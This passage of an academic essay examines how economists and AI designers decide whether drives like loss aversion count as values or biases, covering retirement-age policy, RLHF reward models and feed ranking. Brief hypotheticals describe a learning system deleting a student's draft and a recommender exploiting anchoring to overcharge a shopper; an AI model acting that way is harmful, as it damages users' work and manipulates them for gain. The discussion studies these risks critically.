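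Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating frames from options by asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red when an adviser picks it, so its color is part of the option. If the person choosing has just heard the number 90, that is a fact about the person, so it belongs to the frame.

The shopper will pay up to $25 for a bottle of wine after hearing the number 10, and up to $45 after hearing 90. Suppose these are the only two frames. At $20, the shopper buys the bottle in both frames, so buying is better. At $50, the shopper leaves it in both, so leaving it is better. At $35, the shopper buys it in one frame and leaves it in the other, so the rule cannot rank the two options.

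The rule never ranks options in a circle, and no other rule that always respects people's choices ranks more options. But it ranks few options when people are easily swayed. It gives no ranking for the shopper at any price between $25 and $45. It also gives none for the 150/100 gamble if someone refuses it when Kahneman describes it as a gain or a loss but accepts it when he describes it as a change in total wealth.

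Bernheim and Rangel recommend accepting such gaps. They also let the adviser exclude frames that confuse or manipulate people, and warn that choices might be almost useless as a guide if every conceivable frame counted. Excluding the frame in which the shopper hears 90 would settle what to do at $35, but the adviser would need a reason to exclude that frame rather than the other.

### Making the verdict explicit

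Economists often explain puzzling behaviour by supposing that people act as if an option had a hidden cost. For example, employees who keep the pension contribution rate their employer set act as if changing it were costly. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, note that this cost may be a real burden or just a convenient way to model the behaviour. They treat the choice between these readings as an explicit judgement and ask which policy is best under each.

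We can write this judgement as a weight, w. It is 1 if the drive counts fully as a value, so the hidden cost is real, and 0 if it is a bias.

Suppose that 100 employees act as if changing their contribution rate cost €200. Seventy want to save 3% of their pay and thirty want to save 6%, and having the other group's rate costs an employee €150. If the employer sets the default at 3%, nobody changes it, and the thirty lose a total of €4,500. If the employer instead sets a default so unsuitable that keeping it would cost each employee €500, everyone switches to the rate they want. This wastes €20,000 if switching really costs €200, and nothing if the cost is an illusion. If the switching cost is given weight w, the unsuitable default has a weighted cost of €20,000w, so it beats the 3% default only if w is below 0.225.

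Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, find the same conflict in a broad class of models. They show that the best default can't be determined without deciding whether people stick with defaults out of a real preference or by mistake. A verdict of preference favours the default that the fewest people will reject, while a verdict of mistake favours pushing everyone to choose for themselves. The case for pushing people to choose is weaker if they choose badly.

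Bernheim and a co-author (2020) later pointed out that these two extremes are best only under restrictive conditions. If the employer and the employees agree about what saving is worth, a weighted version of minimising opt-outs is approximately best. Some years before Goldin and Reck's paper, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans* that the best default in American workplace pensions depends on why employees stick with it and on which of their choices we count as evidence of their welfare.

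### Two workers and two reforms

Reck and Seibold apply the same method to loss aversion, with more encouraging results. For example, two imaginary workers, Marta and Otto, can each earn €1,000 a month, and the normal retirement age is 65. Working past that age feels to them like losing free time, so each acts as if every month of it cost an extra €400.

Without the sense of loss, Marta's first month of work after 65 would cost her €825 in tiredness and missed free time. The extra €400 brings this to €1,225, so she retires at 65. Otto likes his job more, so his first extra month costs him only €325, and each later month costs €50 more than the one before. His sixth month costs €575, or €975 with the extra €400, so he works it. The seventh would cost €1,025 with the €400 included, so he stops after six.

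Suppose the government raises the normal age by one month. Marta no longer sees the next month as a loss, so she works it and gains €1,000 − €825 = €175. Otto still stops after his sixth month, but only five of his months now feel like losses. This makes him €400 better off if the losses are real and changes nothing for him if they are an illusion.

The government could instead leave the normal age alone and pay a bonus of €50 for each month worked after it. This is too little to change Marta's decision, but Otto now works a seventh month. The bonus only moves money from the government to Otto, so the effect on total welfare depends on his extra month of work, which produces €1,000 at a cost of €625 if his loss aversion is a bias, or €1,025 if it is a value.

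| Reform | Worker | If loss aversion is a bias (w = 0) | If it is a value (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal age one month later | Marta | +€175 | +€175 |
| Normal age one month later | Otto | 0 | +€400 |
| €50 bonus per late month | Marta | 0 | 0 |
| €50 bonus per late month | Otto | +€375 | −€25 |

Raising the normal retirement age doesn't require deciding whether loss aversion is a value or a bias. But the bonus is a good idea only if Otto was wrong to retire when he did.

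Reck and Seibold's general model works in the same way. Let x be the free time a person has in retirement, y the money they have to spend, and r the free time they would have if they retired at the normal age. The person acts to maximise

u(x) + y + v(x, r),

where u(x) is what the free time is worth in itself and v(x, r) is the sense of gain or loss from comparing x with r. In the simplest version, v is −Λ(r − x) when x is less than r and zero otherwise. For Marta and Otto, Λ is €400 a month. The person's welfare is

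u(x) + y + w × v(x, r),

so the judgement weight affects how we evaluate the outcome but not what the person does. (Reck and Seibold write this weight as π and consider only the values 0 and 1.)

When r rises a little, the welfare of anyone who is not exactly at the reference point changes by

−(1 − w) × vₓ × xᵣ + w × vᵣ.

Here vₓ is how much v rises with a little more free time. When r rises, xᵣ is how much more free time the person takes, and vᵣ is how much v changes if the person does nothing differently. Reck and Seibold call the part with (1 − w) the behavioural effect and the part with w the direct effect.

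Which of the reform's two effects counts depends on whether loss aversion is a value or a bias. If it is a value, the person has already made the best choice by the right standard, so a small change in what they do hardly matters, just as a small step near the top of a hill hardly changes your height. The direct effect still counts because it changes the size of a real loss. If loss aversion is a bias, there is no real loss to change, so the direct effect disappears. But the person has stopped short of the best choice, and a reform that moves them towards it does them good.

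Raising the normal retirement age lowers the reference point, r, which can discourage people from taking too much free time and also makes their losses smaller. These two effects never conflict for the same person, as long as each extra month of loss feels as bad as the last. Someone exactly at the reference point, like Marta, gains the same amount whether loss aversion is a value or a bias.

A bonus for working longer raises the price of free time but doesn't change r or relieve people's losses. It corrects a mistake if they were retiring too early, but otherwise it pays them to do extra work that produces less than the value of the free time they give up.

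### What happened in Germany

Reck and Seibold used pension records for German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. These workers were roughly thirty times as likely to retire in the month they reached that age as the pattern at nearby ages would predict. Financial incentives do not explain this spike, because each year of delay raised a worker's pension by 6% after 65 but by 3.6% or less before it, which gave workers a reason not to retire at exactly 65.

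Reck and Seibold estimated from the size of the spike that each month worked past the normal age feels as if it costs an extra 46% of gross pay. For a worker on the average wage of about €2,400 a month, that is about €1,100. In the group they studied, 46% of workers retired at the normal age, like Marta, and 15% retired later, like Otto.

They then simulated two reforms that each delay retirement by an average of four and a half months. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66. The other keeps it at 65 and raises the yearly credit for retiring later from 6% to 10.44%. The table gives the average effect per worker in euros, valued at age 65.

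| | Normal age raised to 66 | Credit raised to 10.44% |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Workers' spending over their lives | +4,230 | +12,147 |
| Burden of extra work | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| Total if loss aversion is a bias (w = 0) | +7,638 | +8,219 |
| Change in the sense of loss | +1,111 | −8,743 |
| Total if loss aversion is a value (w = 1) | +8,749 | −523 |

Raising the normal retirement age improves total welfare whether loss aversion is a bias or a value. Raising the delayed retirement credit improves welfare slightly more if loss aversion is a bias, but reduces it if loss aversion is a value, because it leads people to retire further past a normal age that has not changed.

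A government that gives some weight to each reading can average the two totals, since w does not affect what workers do. The higher credit is then worth 8,219 − 8,742w euros per worker, which is positive unless w is above about 0.94. But raising the normal age is worth more than raising the credit once w exceeds about 0.06. A government with serious doubts about both readings should therefore prefer the higher age, though either reform would probably do some good.

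The dispute over the credit is also mainly about its size. A small rise, from 6% to 6.48%, gains €556 per worker if loss aversion is a bias and €45 if it is a value. It helps in both cases because the current credit gives workers slightly less than the pension system saves when they delay. But the best credit is 20.4% a year if loss aversion is a bias and 7.8% if it is a value.

These totals count a euro for the pension system as equal to a euro for a worker. They also assume that the government does not cut anyone's benefits when it raises the normal age, though in practice it usually does. Reck and Seibold show in their *Supplemental Appendix* that such a cut leaves the totals unchanged, because the system gains what workers lose. But the average worker is then €2,379 worse off on the bias reading and €1,268 worse off on the value reading. The verdict on the reform as a whole is still the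 same on both readings, and on both the average worker would have reason to oppose it.

### Where the agreement ends

In the simplest model, the government should raise the normal retirement age as far as it can. Reck and Seibold do not recommend this, and in the published version of their study (2026) they claim benefits only for "local increases".

Workers may also be averse to losing income, which is a reason for caution. Someone who retires at 63 may feel the loss of the money they would have had by waiting until 65, and raising the normal age to 66 makes that loss look bigger. For each worker, the change is still either good on both readings or bad on both, but the totals can differ because they include different people. On the bias reading, only people who change their behaviour matter, and most of them retire at the normal age. On the value reading, the losses of people who retire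 earlier or later and do nothing differently also matter.

How much this matters depends on when the workers in the spike would otherwise have retired. Aversion to losing free time makes some people retire at the normal age instead of later, while aversion to losing income makes others wait until the normal age instead of retiring sooner. Reck and Seibold estimate that about 13% of the workers in the spike waited for this second reason. With that estimate, raising the normal age to 66 gains €7,630 per worker if loss aversion is a bias and €2,713 if it is a value.

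The reform is justified up to a share of 18% on the value reading and about 40% on the bias reading. Between those figures, the government would need to decide whether loss aversion is a value or a bias. The estimate of 13% leaves little room for error, and it depends on an assumption about when people would have retired without a normal age. Even if it is correct, only the first step is the same on both readings, because the best normal age is above 68 on the bias reading and slightly below 66 on the value reading.

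The two readings can also disagree about a single worker if losses matter less as they grow. Suppose the government lowered the normal retirement age to 50. Most people would then work so far past it that one more month of "loss" would hardly matter to them, and they would retire roughly when they wanted to. This corrects loss aversion if it is a bias, but imposes a very large loss on nearly everyone if it is a value. Reck and Seibold say there is little evidence that losses fade like this in choices without risk, and the problem would not arise for workers close to the normal age.

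### Who sets the weight, and which readings are missing

Reck and Seibold leave the choice of w to the "social planner", which in practice means officials and politicians, who may choose the weight that supports a reform they already want. If they state the weight openly, other people can at least see how much depends on it, as they can from the figure of 0.94 for the higher credit.

Bernheim and colleagues argue that overruling people's free choices requires a high standard of proof, which would keep w close to 1 until there was good evidence of a mistake. That is a sensible default for an adviser who could leave a client alone, but a government with a normal retirement age must set it somewhere, and any age it picks will influence people.

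Researchers who think a person's considered view settles the matter could try to measure w by asking workers whether, after careful thought, they endorse their reluctance to work past the normal age. If 70% did, and these workers were otherwise similar to the rest, the total effect of a reform would be the same as if w were 0.7. Researchers can't get this percentage from retirement records, and the experiments on reconsidered choices suggest that it would depend partly on how interviewers explained the question.

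Even when a conclusion holds on every reading, so that no weights are needed, it is only as secure as the list of readings. Adding a reading can break an agreement but never create one, so a short list makes conclusions look more robust than they are. Supervaluation has the same weakness, as does any machine that acts only when its interpretations of a person agree.

Marta may retire at 65 because she dislikes losing free time after that age. Reck and Seibold describe another possibility that most economists leave out, which is that she wants to retire at 64 but keeps working because free time before the normal age hardly seems to count. Her choices fit both accounts, just as the gambler's choices fit many combinations of a and b. If the second account is right, the value and bias verdicts on her discounting of early free time would still agree about the reform, but both would imply that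 raising the normal age makes her worse off.

Reck and Seibold give evidence against this account. Retirements fall sharply just after 65, which suggests that most workers in the spike would otherwise have retired later. They also cite studies of how the brain responds to losses. This evidence makes the usual account more likely for most German workers, but it does not come from the agreement between w = 0 and w = 1.

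Both readings also assume that workers will measure their losses from 66 as soon as the government announces the new age. There is good evidence that such reforms change when people retire. But someone who has planned for decades to stop at 65 may keep measuring losses from that age, and may also feel that the government has broken a promise. The new normal age does not spare that worker the loss, and the model has no term for the broken promise.

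## How learning systems separate values from biases

Designers of learning systems have to decide whether to treat drives such as loss aversion as values or biases, but they usually build that decision into a formula without comment. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. These papers use preferences instead, often expressed as choices between two options.

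### The standard formula

Most systems that learn from choices assume that people choose well but not perfectly. The usual version is

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward),

so the chance of choosing an option rises steeply with its reward. The number β, which researchers call the rationality parameter, measures how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always take the best option. With two options, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B)).

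The gambler can take the 150/100 bet or refuse it and get nothing. Suppose we measure reward in dollars and set β to 0.1. If losses count the same as gains, the bet is worth +25 and the odds of accepting are exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1, so the gambler would accept about 92% of the time. If losses count double, the bet is worth −25 and the gambler would refuse about 92% of the time.

Now suppose the doubling is an error, so the bet is worth +$25 to the gambler, but they refuse it 92 times out of 100. The formula can't produce that refusal rate for a bet with positive value. Lowering β makes the gambler's choices more random, but even at zero they would refuse only half the time. A system using the formula will therefore infer that the bet is worth about −$25 to the gambler and treat the eight acceptances as mistakes. Changing β changes the size of that estimate but not its sign, and more observations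 of the same pattern only increase the system's confidence.

The normative assumption is that people choose what they value more often than what they don't. If so, mistakes can explain only a minority of choices between the two, and a drive that determines most of those choices counts as a value.

The gambler's eight acceptances could be errors or reasonable choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists derive the same formula by assuming that each option carries an extra reward that the person can see and the researcher can't. Under that assumption, the gambler had a good reason for each acceptance. Some machine-learning researchers treat the acceptances as errors instead, but both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice.

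### How chatbots inherit it

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, so that differences in score account for the picks. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The link between scores and picks is the standard formula for two options:

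P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(score of A − score of B))).

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically use one fixed β for every rater and every question. They illustrate the danger with Tversky and Kahneman's puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

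If three out of four raters prefer the wrong answer and β is 1, the reward model will score it about 1.1 points (ln 3) higher than the right one. The chatbot then learns to give the wrong answer, because the formula treats the raters' shared error as something they want.

### Modelling biases and learning them

An early remedy was to write known biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that can be modeled by dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d.

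Suppose lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut feels worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the café only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in. Someone who foresees this temptation may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

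Evans and colleagues showed their program an agent that ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model that doesn't account for impatience infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. This only weakly supports the program's answer, but it shows that many people don't equate what someone chooses most with what they like best.

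The normative assumption is that Alice's values are the undiscounted figures, 10 and 6. If she values eating soon for its own sake, the program has classed that value as a bias.

A learning system can also do harm by assuming the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

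Shah and colleagues therefore tried to use a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. They simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisier version. To test each method, they inferred the agent's reward, computed the best plan for that reward, and measured how much of the available true reward the plan would collect.

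| What the system assumed | True reward collected, average over all agents | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The agent follows the standard noisy formula | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| The agent's rewards are known on most of the grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The agent is close to a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Only that the agent plans the same way on every grid | 2.6% | 72.4% |

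The system in the last row predicted moves best for every type of agent but learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. The impossibility theorems would lead us to expect this. Evans and colleagues had given a human example, in which a model predicts a daily smoker's behaviour well but does not detect the smoker's wish to quit.

Learning the bias helped when the system also had some known rewards or an assumption about the agent's competence. But neural networks plan imprecisely. When agents planned perfectly, an exact planner that assumed they did collected 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards collected about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in the ones they know about. Someone still has to supply the normative assumption, either by declaring that people are nearly rational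 or by saying what they wanted on some occasions.

### Discounting feedback that looks biased

Horter and colleagues keep the standard formula but let β vary from one comparison to the next. They ask a language model to estimate the probability, D, that the rater's pick reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a pick with D = 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, and a pick with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. Three raters who make the usual mistake about Linda then count for about 0.05 between them, against 0.98 for one rater who gets it right, so the right answer earns the higher score.

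Researchers compared training with a fixed β and an adjusted β on about 29,000 questions covering 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before training, less than 2% after training with the fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. When the raters preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with the adjusted β was right 53.5% of the time.

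These large gains depend on how well the judge can detect each bias. The model improved by more than 80 points on all 21 biases that the judge could detect with over 85% accuracy, and by at most one point on the four where the judge's accuracy was close to chance. The method also discounts suspect picks without reversing them, so it works only if some raters picked the other answer.

The normative assumption is that people have true preferences hidden by cognitive biases, and that the judge can recognise those biases. Probability theory supplies the right answer in the Linda problem, but no comparable standard does so for the gambler. Horter and colleagues mention people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains as an example of simplified reasoning, but they don't argue that it is a mistake.

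The researchers themselves ask what it means to recover a true preference that differs from the one a person expressed, and they warn of "the risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule explicit feedback. They defend their method by saying that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem but a poor one for the Allais choices, which psychologists have studied for decades and which some people still stand by after hearing the argument against them.

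### Testing the user

A system could also try to find out whether a particular user is biased. Choices alone can't reveal a fixed distortion in what the user sees, but Biechy and colleagues measured how quickly an intervention can expose confirmation bias.

In their simulations of slot-machine players, this bias also left users worse off. After 1,000 plays, users who discounted bad news about a favourite machine had fallen 17 times as far short of the best possible result as unbiased users. An observer who forced the favourite to lose could tell the two types apart after 16 rounds, with about 95% accuracy if both types were equally common. Forcing losses only when users chose the favourite themselves took 27 rounds, but imposed about ten forced losses on an unbiased user instead of 16. Nobody has shown whether observation alone could reveal this kind of bias.

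Biechy and colleagues don't recommend the test for real users. They think designers should never be allowed to fabricate outcomes, and sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away. They suggest low-stakes studies that use real counter-evidence and have the participants' consent.

The test's normative assumption is that the user cares only about winning. A person who kept playing the same machine because they were fond of it would therefore fail in the same way as someone who couldn't take in bad news. But people can be loyal without misperceiving the facts. Football supporters, for example, stay with a losing team for years while knowing the scores.

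### People who are still learning

Someone new to an activity may choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices, for example those of a viewer trying different kinds of film. They prove results for two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can find this learner's favourite by predicting that they will repeat their last choice, but generally can't learn anything else. A viewer who watches a thriller every night may dislike all other films or like every kind equally. Either way, the viewer loses nothing by watching thrillers, so the choices look the same.

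A Boltzmann learner's estimates also approach the truth, but the learner keeps choosing by the standard noisy formula. If the viewer ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth ln 2 ≈ 0.7 more to them than comedies, and comedies ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more than documentaries. The observer can work out how much less the viewer likes documentaries because the viewer still occasionally watches one. The observer learns more from this viewer's continuing mistakes, but only by assuming that large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

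Both cases rest on the normative assumption that practice brings people's choices closer to what they value. This is often reasonable, as with the toddler who learned to take the cupcake and leave the cricket. But it rules out by definition the user with confirmation bias, who can keep playing a poor machine forever. An observer that makes this assumption will record a habit as a preference if the viewer never outgrows it.

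### When beliefs are unknown too

Economists who study choices over time have to infer people's beliefs and patience as well as their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 211 such unknown numbers in a model with ten situations and two possible actions, where behaviour supplies only ten numbers to infer them from.

Economists usually fill the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They also fix the reward of one action in each situation. A study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, set the reward for stopping at zero. If the fixed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while getting the other rewards wrong.

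Rational expectations can turn a false belief into a value. Suppose a different gambler counts losses once but thinks the coin lands heads only 35% of the time. To them the 150/100 bet is worth

0.35 × 150 − 0.65 × 100 = −12.5,

so they refuse it. An economist who assumes they know the coin is fair has to explain the refusal some other way, and will conclude that they count losses at least one and a half times. A helper could have cleared up the matter by telling them about the coin.

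A learning system can also infer a person's beliefs by assuming what they value. Researchers estimated what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming that a server cares only about winning the game. That assumption is sensible for professionals but less sensible for a parent playing against a small child. A parent who serves gently might look badly mistaken about which serves win points.

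Researchers can identify a person's rewards up to a constant by observing them in two environments that respond to their actions in sufficiently different ways. But the researchers have to assume that the person wants the same things and chooses in the same way in both environments. For a drive that depends on the setting, such as anchoring, that assumption is part of what is in dispute.

### What a feed rewards and what its users want

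Social media companies use these assumptions on a large scale. In April 2023, Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. In the company's earlier randomised experiments, users spent more time on the platform with a feed ranked this way than with one that showed the newest posts first, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred the ranked feed.

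In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues also surveyed users. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each post, including whether the user wanted to see posts like it. Users choose whom to follow, so without the newest posts for comparison, an angry feed might only show that they follow angry people.

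The table gives the difference between the algorithm's posts and the newest posts. One standard deviation is the typical spread among the newest posts.

| Measure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

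Milli and colleagues also found that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. When the researchers built a feed from the posts each user said they valued most, it was less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's views.

Engagement is a poor measure of what people value because they respond to things for different reasons. Someone may reply to an angry post because they care about the injustice it describes or because they can't resist a quarrel they will regret, and an algorithm that counts replies treats both the same.

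The survey answers are better evidence of what users endorse, but they don't fully match users' values either. People judged single posts just after reading them and never used the feed their answers would produce. Some may have answered as the reader they would like to be, and others may have rejected posts that annoyed them but told them something they needed to know. Some of these answers might change after careful thought. If favoring one's own side is partly a bias, ranking posts by stated preference may strengthen that bias while reducing anger.

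Engagement also conflicts with the broader values people say they hold. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with those users' stated values, and attributed the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself. Return visits, which some researchers have proposed using as a sign of deeper preferences, can reflect addiction as well as what people value, as when smokers go back for cigarettes.

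### Learning preferences with labels

If behaviour can't separate values from biases, designers could tell the system which are values. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) presents an argument for this that he developed with Rebecca Gorman. They hold that a system should learn people's preferences, labelled as such, rather than learn their biases first and then infer the preferences from behaviour. They base this on a model of a recommendation system and hold that it applies however powerful the system is.

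Their reason is that a system that has information about people's biases can exploit those people without giving them anything in return. If it has learned about the shopper's anchoring, it can mention the number 90 and collect $45 for a bottle of wine that is worth $30 to them. A system that has learned only what the bottle is worth to the shopper has to find a better wine to charge more.

This is a good argument about which knowledge is more dangerous, but the two kinds are hard to separate. A system that has learned what the shopper values and has data on what they pay can infer that something is distorting the price. Gorman and Armstrong accept that a system learning human values will inevitably learn about irrationality too.

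Their proposal also presupposes that someone can write the labels correctly. That is easy for anchoring, but we don't know whether to label the gambler's loss aversion a value or a bias. Suppose the gambler has already committed to the 150/100 bet, and a system offers to cancel it for $10. The gambler weighs losses double when choosing, so the bet feels worth −25 and the fee −20, and they pay. If their loss aversion is a value, they are better off by 5. If it is a bias, they have paid $10 to give up a bet worth $25 to them, and are worse off by 35.

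A system trained with the label "preference" will classify this sale as help, and one trained with the label "bias" will classify it as exploitation. If there is no fact about which label is right, whoever writes the label makes the normative assumption for the gambler. Labelling the drive "unsettled" would be more honest, but the system would still need a way to decide whether to offer the deal.

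## How a system should act when the interpretations disagree

A system that labels the gambler's loss aversion "unsettled" still has to choose when a bet comes up. Suppose a software assistant can accept or decline bets for the gambler, and someone offers the 150/100 gamble again. Accepting is worth +25 to the gambler if their loss aversion is a bias and −25 if it is a value, and declining is worth 0 either way. Assume both readings are acceptable and no fact favours either.

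The assistant could average the two readings. If the value reading has a judgement weight of w, accepting is worth

(1 − w) × 25 + w × (−25) = 25 − 50w,

so the assistant accepts if w is below 0.5. Other rules do without weights, and the table compares them. It also shows a better bet, which wins $250 or loses $100. That bet is worth 125 − 50 = +75 if loss aversion is a bias and 125 − 100 = +25 if it is a value, so every rule accepts it.

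| Rule | 150/100 gamble | 250/100 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average the readings | Accept if w is below 0.5 | Accept |
| Act only if the readings agree | Leave it to the gambler | Accept |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | Decline | Accept |
| Pick a reading at random and act on it | Accept about half the time | Accept |
| Ask the gambler which reading to use | Depends on the answer | Accept without asking |

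### Averages, agreement and worst cases

Averaging is at least consistent, and it stays within the acceptable range. It gives the same answer as setting a, the weight that losses really have for the gambler, to 1 + w. For example, an assistant with w = 0.3 counts every lost dollar as 1.3 dollars, whatever the bet.

If loss aversion were in fact either a value or a bias, w could be a probability that evidence could correct. Without such a fact, the designer has to choose w, and moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the assistant's decision. If the designer picks a low figure, the assistant places bets that the gambler would refuse, and the designer may describe this as helping the gambler.

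Epistemicists about vagueness would reply that w is a probability after all. *Indeterminate Oughts*, by J. Robert G. Williams, discusses someone at a party who said something that was a borderline case of promising Mary their vote, and who remembers every word of it. Epistemicists think that a sharp line separates promising from not promising, although nobody can find it, so the voter is uncertain in the ordinary way and can weigh the possibilities as usual. Williams points out that this doesn't fit well with how we treat such cases. People who are uncertain can wonder about the answer and look for evidence, but both seem out of place once someone knows that there is no answer. Even if the epistemicists are right about the word "bias", their view gives the assistant no way to work out what w should be.

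If a system acts only when all the readings agree, the designer doesn't have to weight them. This rule would allow a small rise in Germany's normal retirement age, for example, because it does good on both readings. The rule's main failure is that the system may rarely be able to act, since any added reading can block an action. Suppose the designer adds a reading on which the gambler really minds losses three times as much as gains. On that reading, the gamble with an even chance of winning 250 or losing 100 is worth 125 − 150 = −25, so the assistant can no longer accept it.

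Leaving the choice to the gambler is also less neutral than it sounds. This gambler will refuse the bet, just as if the assistant had adopted the value reading. If nobody can reach the gambler, the assistant has to leave things as they are. A gambler who has not placed the bet then stays out of it, while one who has already placed it, and could cancel for free, stays in, even though the bet's possible outcomes and the readings are the same in both cases. An assistant that tries not to take a view on loss aversion therefore ends up favouring whatever the person already has.

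The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but the most pessimistic interpretation determines it. Once the designer adds the interpretation that counts losses three times as heavily as gains, the assistant declines every bet that risks $100 to win less than $300. This may suit someone who could not afford to lose, but for most people it would mean adopting the most cautious account of their values that anyone had thought of.

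### Picking a reading at random

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) explores a stranger rule. The main example is about Alpha, a man who cares only about his own future and is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. It will change him so much that no fact settles whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still him. A broker offers Alpha a deal in which Omega will receive thousands of dollars if Alpha gives up $100 he would otherwise spend on a few last nights of partying.

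| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Keep the money | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha, he could average the outcomes. Investing would be worth 0 and keeping the money −40, so he should invest. But in the indeterminate case, Williams says, we know what each column contains but have no rule for combining them.

If Alpha always invested, he would be treating Omega as definitely himself, and if he never invested, as definitely someone else. He could instead invest only when the prize was large enough, as averaging recommends. Williams argues that this pattern makes sense only if there is a hidden fact about whether Omega is Alpha, or if statements can be partly true, and many philosophers of vagueness accept neither.

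The remaining approach is to be inconstant. On this approach, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one acceptable interpretation, and Alpha should choose among the permissible options at random, giving each a probability equal to the share of acceptable interpretations that favour it. Suppose every value of a from 1 to 2 is acceptable and counts equally. Accepting the 150/100 gamble is right when a is below 1.5, so Alpha should accept half the time. If the prize were $180, accepting would be right when a was below 1.8, so Alpha should accept 80% of the time.

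This rule allows little compromise. Suppose the assistant could take half the bet, to win $75 or lose $50. With only the two original readings, the half bet is worth +12.5 on the bias reading and −12.5 on the value reading. Taking the whole bet is better on the first and declining is better on the second, so the half bet is never best and the rule forbids it. Yet many financial advisers would recommend something like it to a client who was unsure, which is a reason to doubt the rule.

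Picking afresh each time can also leave the gambler worse off on either reading. Suppose the assistant picks the bias reading and accepts the 150/100 gamble, then picks the value reading and pays $10 to cancel it. The gambler is now worse off by 10 if loss aversion is a bias and by 20 if it is a value, and would have lost nothing by declining the gamble. In the abstract of *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams therefore adds that people's choices in such cases "once made constrain how they will choose in the future". Someone constrained in this way might remain undecided and only keep their later choices consistent with earlier ones, or they might really make up their mind when they have to act, even though they have no better reason for one answer than for the other.

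In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss defends the view that no basic rule of rationality ties what people do now to what they did earlier, and as part of that defence objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. The designer of an assistant doesn't have to resolve that dispute, because customers will not want to pay for bets that their assistant places and then cancels, whatever rationality requires.

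The greater difficulty is that Williams's account is about people making up their own minds. Nobody wrongs a gambler who arbitrarily decides to stop worrying about losses, but an assistant that arbitrarily decides this for the gambler has taken a decision that was theirs. The assistant may also treat two identical customers differently, and the best explanation either could get is that the software picked different readings.

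### Asking when there is something to find out

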